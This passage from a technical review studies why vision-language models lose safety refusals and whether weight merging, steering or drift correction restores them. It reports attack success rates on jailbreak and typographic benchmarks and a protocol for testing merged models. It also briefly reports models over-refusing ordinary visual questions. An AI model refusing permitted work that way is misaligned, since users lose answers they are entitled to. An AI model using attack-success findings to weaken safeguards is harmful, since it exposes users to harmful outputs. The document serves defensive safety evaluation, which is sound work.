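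Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* that adding an image shifts the model's hidden states away from the region that text-only inputs occupy. Shifting them back while the model was running, without retraining, reduced LLaVA-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 61.53% to as little as 3.15%.

Zhang and colleagues got a much weaker result when they tested this method on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The share of harmful answers to MM-SafetyBench requests fell from 38.6% to 17.6%, and refusals rose only from 25.4% to 37.6%. They also found that this method and three similar ones each lowered average MMBench scores by 21% to 32%. The correction probably helps, but the evidence is more mixed than the original result suggests.

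*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that images and other non-text inputs reduced the separation between harmful and harmless inputs along the refusal direction. The stronger this drift was, the more often attacks succeeded. Counteracting the drift by a fixed amount separated the groups again and made the models safer. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) describes a related effect in models that take several kinds of input, where the refusal signal fades in the middle layers.

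### Can an image request still trigger refusal?

Zhang and colleagues tested the threshold directly in four vision-language models. They derived the refusal direction from text alone, then measured how far they had to push the hidden states of harmless requests before the model refused. They set separate thresholds for text and images and counted the harmful requests beyond them. As a control, they pushed 50 harmless image requests by the same distance along the refusal direction and at right angles to it.

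| Vision-language model | Harmful text beyond threshold | Harmful image requests beyond threshold | Harmless image requests refused, pushed towards refusal | Harmless image requests refused, pushed at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 31.9% | 0.0% | 78% | 4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 7B | 31.8% | 0.0% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.6% | 42.6% | 92% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 89.0% | 51.9% | 82% | 0% |

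A direction found using only text can evidently make these models refuse when an image is present. But the requests in the pushing test were harmless, so the test shows only that the models can still produce a refusal. It does not show that they would recognise harm in an image and refuse because of it.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy trains the model to move harmful image requests just past the threshold while leaving harmless ones where they are. With 200 pairs of training prompts, it raised average refusal on held-out MM-SafetyBench requests to 99.8% and lowered the average MMBench score by about 1%. Because the training included harmful images, this result doesn't show that training on text alone would have been enough.

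In a baseline more relevant to merging, they trained only the part that connects the image encoder to the backbone, on the same amount of data. Average refusal of harmful image requests rose from 38.1% to 70.8%. An ordinary merge instead changes the backbone and leaves the connecting part alone. Training the connecting part also lowered MMBench scores by about 10%, so some of the extra refusals may have been indiscriminate.

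These figures are comparable only within the same experiment. LLaVA-1.5 refused 0.6% of the image requests in the paper's first experiment but 25.4% in a later one that used 772 of the same 972 requests, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed.

### Text directions can pick out harmful images

D'Incà and colleagues provide better evidence that models can recognise harm in images, because they tested harmful and harmless images together. They took a refusal direction from text, measured the average effect of randomly coloured images on the hidden states, and subtracted that effect. They then pushed an input towards refusal only if its corrected hidden state already pointed that way. The method used no harmful images. The models' task was to caption each picture:

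| Vision-language model | Harmful images refused before | After | Harmless images refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Molmo2 had refused almost nothing, even though its hidden states contained enough information to separate most harmful images from most harmless ones. The correction was essential because without it, Molmo2 refused 97.1% of the harmful images and 99.2% of the harmless ones.

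The method also worked on video, though how well varied by model. On requests that paired unsafe videos with innocent-looking prompts, refusal rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's score on the university-level questions in MMMU from 50.8% to 38.2%.

D'Incà and colleagues found that images in general push hidden states towards refusal, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that the states for harmful images fall short of it. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured each image request relative to the average harmless one, which removes any shift that all images share. Safety depends on the remaining distance between harmful and harmless images, which both teams found to be small before any correction.

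None of this proves that the ability to recognise harmful images came from text training, because the developers of these recent models may have included some image safety data. Steering experiments also have limits. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied refusals for a different reason, that the image doesn't contain enough information to answer a question. Steering increased refusals in all 21 comparisons, by 1.1 to 15.1 points, but the paper cautions that this doesn't show that an unmodified model uses the same direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) argues that one direction doesn't capture everything about refusal, so the threshold formula is a simplification.

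The trigger explanation also covers only part of the problem, because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to harm that could be expressed in text. If an image is harmful in a way that text can't express, the original chat model has probably never learned to refuse anything like it, so the missing-training explanation fits better.

### A text-trained skill that carried over to images

Merging can make a skill learned from text work on images, at least when the skill isn't refusal. Li, Lin and colleagues merged Llama-3.2-Vision with a reward model trained only to score text, then tested the result on VL-RewardBench. Each question in this benchmark has an image and two answers, and the model must pick the better one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

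| Model | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 42.9% | – |
| Text reward model | – | 38.9% |
| Merged, weighted average | 51.0% | 39.8% |
| Merged, task vectors added | 57.9% | 44.9% |
| Merged, DARE then task vectors added | 59.7% | 44.5% |

Both original models did worse than guessing, while the best merged model scored nearly 60%. Its score fell by 15 points without the images, so it was using them to judge the answers. This is evidence against any general claim that skills trained on text can't apply to images after a merge.

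Plain interpolation barely beat guessing. Merging also helped more on some kinds of questions than on others. On questions about hallucination, where an answer may describe something that isn't in the image, the best merge scored 61.7%, compared with 38.4% for the vision model and 31.4% for the reward model. On general instructions it scored 49.2%, no better than guessing. In a separate test on the standard version of MMMU-Pro, where the merged model had to choose the best of eight candidate answers, it did slightly better without the image.

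Judging answers may also be easier to transfer than refusal. The reward model always receives a written answer, which it can check against the image. When the harm is only in the picture, a model has to recognise it before there are any words to judge. The study shows that this kind of transfer is possible, but it didn't test whether refusal transfers too.

### What the two explanations predict for a merge

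An invented example shows how the trigger explanation can produce the pattern seen in Lingshu. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 10 along the refusal direction. Adaptation has lowered a typed request's score from 14 to 9, and the same request with its harmful content in an image scores 3. If merging adds 3 to each score, the typed request rises to 12 and the image request to 6, so the model refuses the first but still answers the second. The model would also refuse an image request that scored 8 before the merge.

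If this is right, a merge should help Qwen2.5-VL-7B more than LLaVA-1.5. Over 40% of harmful image requests are already past the threshold in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and others may be close to it, while none are past it in LLaVA-1.5. A larger anchor share might move more image requests past the threshold, but it would also make the model worse at understanding images.

The two explanations make similar predictions for an ordinary merge and differ more clearly when a correction for drift is added:

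| Change to the model | Missing-training explanation | Trigger explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Merge with the text chat model | Text refusals return and image refusals don't | Text refusals return, along with a few image refusals close to the threshold |
| The same merge, plus a drift correction made without harmful images | Harmful images get no more extra refusals than harmless ones | Refusals of harmful images rise much more than refusals of harmless ones |
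| Merge with a model trained to refuse harmful images | Image refusals return | Image refusals return |

The successful merges with a safety-tuned vision-language model therefore can't settle the question, because both explanations predict them.

Lee and colleagues' adapted Llama-2-Chat would be a good model for a decisive experiment. The original Llama-2-Chat had only text safety training, they filtered harmful material out of the visual training data, and the adapted model lost many text refusals that merging or correction might restore. Researchers could test four versions of the adapted model: unchanged, merged with Llama-2-Chat, corrected for drift, and both merged and corrected. They would give each version matching harmful requests in text and in images, along with harmless requests of both kinds.

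If the merge restored text refusals and the correction then extended them to harmful images, the trigger explanation would be right for this model. If text refusals returned but the model still treated harmful images like harmless ones after the correction, the missing-training explanation would look stronger. The researchers would also have to ask each version to describe the images, because a merged model that could no longer tell what they show would fail to refuse for that reason instead.

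Merging the vision-language model with the pretrained Llama 2, which has had no safety training, would be a useful control. If that increased image refusals as much as merging with Llama-2-Chat did, the chat model's refusal training couldn't be the cause.

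## When does merging fail, and what should be tested before a merged model is used?

Merging can't restore refusal at any anchor share if the chat model never refused well, if vision training left the backbone unchanged, or if the two models don't share an ancestor. Simple checks reveal these problems before merging. It is much harder to predict whether a merge that passes these checks will work, so the merged model needs testing on harmful requests, harmless requests and images before anyone relies on it.

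### Shared ancestry and available weights

Averaging two models can fail even when they have the same layout. Sung, Li and colleagues showed this in *An Empirical Study of Multimodal Model Merging* (2023), using models much smaller than today's. They took a model with separate transformers for images, for text and for combining the two, and averaged these into one. They then tested how well the result matched pictures with captions from COCO, a standard image collection. When the text transformer had started from BERT, a language model, and the others from BEIT, an image model, merging cut the score from 80.6 to 49.9. Rearranging the units to line them up did not prevent the drop.

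When every transformer had started from BEIT, the score fell only to 71.4. Training one transformer on images and text first, then starting the rest from copies of it, raised the merged score to 77.7. But these two merged models had further training on the task before the test, and a merge meant to restore refusal usually gets none. When Sung and colleagues merged transformers they had already fine-tuned for the task, the score fell from 80.5 to 50.5, so a common starting point isn't always enough. Averaging an image transformer with a text transformer is a harsher test than averaging two language backbones, so the losses from merging language backbones should usually be smaller.

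Merging requires matching layouts and ancestry, which rules out most pairs of independently developed models. Song and Zheng describe early attempts to merge models with different layouts by working out which parts correspond, but this is still a research problem.

The developer also needs the ancestor's exact weights. For Aya Vision 8B, that means Cohere's further-trained version of Command R7B, not the standard one. If a company offers its chat model only as an online service, nobody outside the company can merge with it.

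### Is there any lost refusal to restore?

If the developers froze the backbone during vision training, it is still the chat model, and interpolation does nothing:

(1 − λ) θ_chat + λ θ_chat = θ_chat

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on Llama 3, describes a vision adapter trained this way, with the language model's weights deliberately left unchanged. The approach still works at a much larger scale. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a frozen 743-billion-parameter text model with about 50 million trained adapter parameters scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of questions with images.

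Subtracting the original chat model's weights from the backbone's shows whether the backbone changed. If every difference is zero and the model still answers typed requests that the chat model refused, the prompt format or the system prompt is the likely cause. Adding a safety vector would still change a frozen backbone, but it could easily cause over-refusal because the backbone has no lost refusals to restore.

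The chat model must also refuse well. *When Skills Meet Safety* reports attack success rates on 400 HarmBench requests of 17% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 48% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, all of them text models. Merging new skills into Mistral, even harmless mathematical ones, left its rate between 51% and 65%. Those merges added skills instead of restoring refusals, but they suggest that merging with a chat model that refuses poorly will produce a model that also refuses poorly. An intermediate merge might refuse more than the chat model does, but a developer shouldn't count on it. Testing the chat model on the harmful text requests takes little effort and gives a realistic target for the merged model.

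### Models that have moved too far from the anchor

Interpolation changes the vision-language model's weights by −λτ, where τ is the task vector. An approximation that Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *FRISM*, use for a different kind of merge shows how the damage to vision should grow:

increase in visual loss ≈ ½ λ² τᵀHτ

H describes how sharply the visual loss curves in each direction around the unmerged model. The formula assumes that visual training had reached a minimum and that the merge is small. Under those assumptions, if a model has moved ten times as far in equally sensitive directions, the same damage occurs at a tenth of the anchor share. A model with very long multimodal training, such as Qwen2-VL-7B, may therefore allow only a small anchor share.

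Later reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long chains of steps before it answers, changes the weights again and can remove more refusals. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* that image-based attacks from the Hades set succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% of the time against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it.

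Other reasoning models lost much less. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven vision-language reasoning models with the models they were built from. Attack success rose by an average of 11.5 percentage points across three benchmarks. The increases for LLaVA-CoT ranged from 28 to 34 points. For MM-Eureka, attack success rose by less than a point on two benchmarks and fell by three points on the third.

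The natural anchor for R1-Onevision is its parent, Qwen2.5-VL, but as with Lingshu, merging is unlikely to restore refusals that the parent never had. In Lou and colleagues' tests, 67.2% of FigStep attacks succeeded against the parent and 72.2% against R1-Onevision.

The evidence that reasoning models merge badly comes from attempts to add reasoning to a model, not to restore refusal. Huang and colleagues added the task vectors of two text reasoning models to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. The strength in this table is the multiplier they applied to the reasoning vector, not an anchor share.

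| Reasoning model added | Strength | Average on six visual reasoning tests | Average on three perception tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.4 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.1 | 46.4 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.15 | 26.9 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.2 | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.1 | 47.2 | 82.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.15 | 46.1 | 82.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.2 | 45.3 | 81.5 |

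With the DeepSeek model, the reasoning average fell by one point at a merging strength of 0.1 and by more than 20 at 0.15. By the approximation above, the loss should have increased only 2.25 times as much at 0.15 as at 0.1. Benchmark scores don't have to follow the loss, but a developer can't assume that slightly more merging will do only slightly more damage.

OpenThinker3 caused no such collapse, although both reasoning models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Models in the same family aren't always closely related, which may explain the difference. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had much more mathematical training, while OpenThinker3 started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

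Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report another failure in *ReasonAny*, where they merged the same DeepSeek model with a safety-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All the models in this table are text models, and a lower HarmBench score means a safer model.

| Text model | GSM8K accuracy | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.4% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.2% | 0.46 |
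| Plain average | 50.4% | 0.31 |
| TIES | 0.8% | 0.02 |
| DARE | 0.5% | 0.00 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3% | 0.08 |

The plain average was worse at mathematics than either original model and closed only about 40% of the safety gap. The TIES and DARE merges no longer produced usable answers, yet they would rank as the safest models in the table by HarmBench score alone. ReasonAny, the researchers' own method, applies changes from at most one of the two models to each weight, and it preserved both mathematical ability and safety.

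The evidence is mixed on whether the distance between two models' weights determines how well they merge. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?*, found that adding a mathematical text model's task vector to LLaVA lowered its score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, from 11.3 to 9.8. They attribute the drop to the mathematical model's much larger weight changes, which overwhelm the visual ones. When they merged only selected layers, the score rose to 13.4. In *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), a penalty that kept image classifiers closer to their starting point improved accuracy after merging, but only by about 0.4 points on average.

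By contrast, *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports that properties of the weights predicted success poorly. The best predictor was how well the base model did the task before fine-tuning. If that holds here, a merge should damage visual skills more than refusals, because the chat model could already refuse but wasn't trained on images. Song and Zheng describe a study in which severe failures were correlated with differences in the models' hidden states and had little to do with conflicts between their weights. A large distance between the weights is therefore a reason to start with a small anchor share and test more carefully, but not to rule out the merge.

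### What to test

A developer should run every test on both the unmerged and the merged model, with the same prompt format and system prompt. The developer should also run the typed tests on the original chat model.

| Test | Possible test material | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful typed requests | HarmBench | The chat model's refusals have not returned |
| The same requests with an irrelevant image | HarmBench with blank or random pictures | Any image at all weakens refusal |
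| Harmful requests written inside an image | FigStep | Refusal works only on typed words |
| Harm that arises only from image and text together | SIUO, MSSBench | The model misses a danger that neither shows alone |
| Harmless look-alikes, typed and in images | XSTest, and harmless lists in FigStep's format | Over-refusal |
| Several kinds of visual question | MMBench, MME, ChartQA | Lost visual ability |
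| Free-form answers | Captions and open questions about images | Broken, evasive or badly formatted answers |

Testing a model on typographic attacks doesn't replace testing it on harm that depends on the combination of image and text. Kimi-VL-Thinking was less safe than its base model on FigStep, a typographic benchmark, where attack success rose by 6.6 points. But it was safer on SIUO, which tests combinations of image and text, where its safety score rose by 10.9 points. Lou and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning helps a model notice subtle dangers.

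A useful diagnostic from their study is to replace each image with a written caption and rerun the test. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 66.5% to 48.2%, so some of the failures depended on the image. For Llama-3.2-Vision 11B, it raised attack success from 38.5% to 58.5%, so images are not always the weak point.

The harmless tests should include ordinary questions about pictures. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three vision-language models to decline whenever an answer was uncertain or not visible in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B then declined 32% of the questions in one set of everyday visual questions and 56% in another, after declining none without the instruction. (The paper labels these figures 0.32% and 0.56%, but they must be fractions, because it also gives a rate of 0.03 for 2,000 questions, which as a percentage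 would be less than one question.) The models' answers still depended on the image when they declined. A merge that restores caution could have a similar effect, and the refusals would look like lost vision on a visual benchmark unless the developer counted them separately. The effect of the instruction is also a good reason to test with the finished product's system prompt.

Testing a merged model on one visual benchmark isn't enough, because merging can lower some scores much more than others. At a strength of 0.1, Huang and colleagues' merge with the DeepSeek model lowered the score on SEEDBench only from 77.0 to 76.5, but lowered the score on ChartQA, which requires reading charts, from 86.2 to 72.9.

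Free-form answers can show damage that is not visible in short answers. In examples from Aissi and colleagues, captions shrank to labels such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot" because the model could no longer form a coherent description. Song and Zheng warn that testing each skill separately can overstate how well a merge worked, so some tests should require several skills at once, such as reading a chart and then explaining it in a requested format.

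Even a merged model that passes all these tests may fail under adaptive testing, as some text models did.

### Why counting refusal phrases is misleading

The simplest way to score answers is to search them for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer opens with an apology. Merging makes the problem worse because it can bring back the chat model's stock phrases without changing the rest of the answer.

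A developer comparing several merges could pick the wrong one, because attack success rates can depend on how the answers are scored. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects examples from earlier research on jailbreaks. In one, phrase matching gave an attack success rate of zero for every model, while another scoring method gave rates as high as 43%. In another, a rule-based method gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the order reversed when ChatGPT judged the answers, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

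AI judges read the whole answer, but they make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such judges on 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial tests and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The judges substantially overestimated how often attacks succeeded.

*When Skills Meet Safety* counted an attack as successful only if two judges agreed. On 100 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, this rule matched the human labels 84% of the time, and its agreement beyond chance was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. One of the judges, HarmBench's own classifier, scored 0.78 by itself, so adding a second judge doesn't guarantee better scoring. The other judge, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.42 and reported attack success rates 10 to 40 points higher. Lee and colleagues relied on Llama Guard 3 for their merges with safety-tuned models, so their absolute rates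 may be somewhat too high.

Human reviewers should label a random sample of answers from each model and each type of test as harmful, refused, harmless and useful, or unusable, without knowing which model wrote them. The unusable label matters because a broken model gives few harmful answers, as the TIES and DARE merges did in Yang and colleagues' study.

### Choosing the anchor share on separate data

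The developer needs one set of questions for choosing λ and another for the final test. Otherwise the chosen merge will look better than it is. Suppose nine merges all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 200 requests. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would average about 7%. Using the same requests for every merge makes the errors more alike and the bias smaller, but doesn't remove it.

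Optimising many coefficients increases the risk, because the search has more ways to fit quirks in the questions. Some tuning is still necessary, because randomly chosen coefficients gave unstable results in Zhao and colleagues' work. Huang and colleagues usually reported the best result from several settings for each competing method, which gave those methods an advantage over their own.

Splitting the questions at random can still leak information between the selection set and the final test. If a typed request is in the selection set, its typographic version should be there too, along with any close rewordings. Keeping some categories of harm entirely for the final test would also show whether the chosen merge works on kinds of request that weren't used to select it.

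### An invented example

Suppose a developer decides in advance that the merged model may lose at most two points in visual accuracy and refuse at most 10% of harmless requests. The selection set includes 2,000 visual questions. All these figures are invented.

| Anchor share (λ) | Visual accuracy | Visual answers newly wrong | Visual answers newly right | Text attack success | Typographic attack success | Harmless requests refused |
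|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | – | – | 40% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 70.1% | 30 | 32 | 31% | 61% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 69.4% | 60 | 48 | 18% | 59% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 110 | 76 | 11% | 57% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 66.0% | 170 | 90 | 9% | 55% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 31.0% | 820 | 40 | 2% | 5% | 3% |

The merge at λ = 0.7 has the lowest attack success rates and refuses the fewest harmless requests, but only because it rarely writes a usable answer. Its ability to understand images has collapsed, as it did in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral at high anchor shares.

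At first sight, λ = 0.3 is the best choice. It loses 1.7 points of visual accuracy, within the limit, and has the lowest text attack success of the merges that meet both limits. But the loss is uncertain. Because both models answered the same questions, only the answers that changed matter, and the standard error of the loss is approximately:

√(newly wrong + newly right) / 2,000 = √186 / 2,000 ≈ 0.7 points

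The true loss could plausibly range from 0.4 to 3.0 points. At λ = 0.2, the measured loss is 0.6 points, and the same calculation gives a plausible range from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 1.6. If the two-point limit is firm, λ = 0.2 is the safer choice, even though more harmful typed requests will succeed. The developer could also try 0.25, or test on more visual questions to narrow the range.

Suppose the final test of λ = 0.2, on new questions, gives a visual loss of 0.8 points, text attack success of 20%, typographic attack success of 60%, and refusal of 6% of harmless requests. The merge has halved the success of text attacks while keeping visual loss and refusals of harmless requests acceptable, but it has barely reduced the success of typographic attacks, where the request is written in an image. The developer would need another remedy for those before letting users upload pictures. If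 the visual loss had instead exceeded two points, the developer would have to reject the merge or collect new test questions before trying another anchor share, since the old questions would have influenced the choice.
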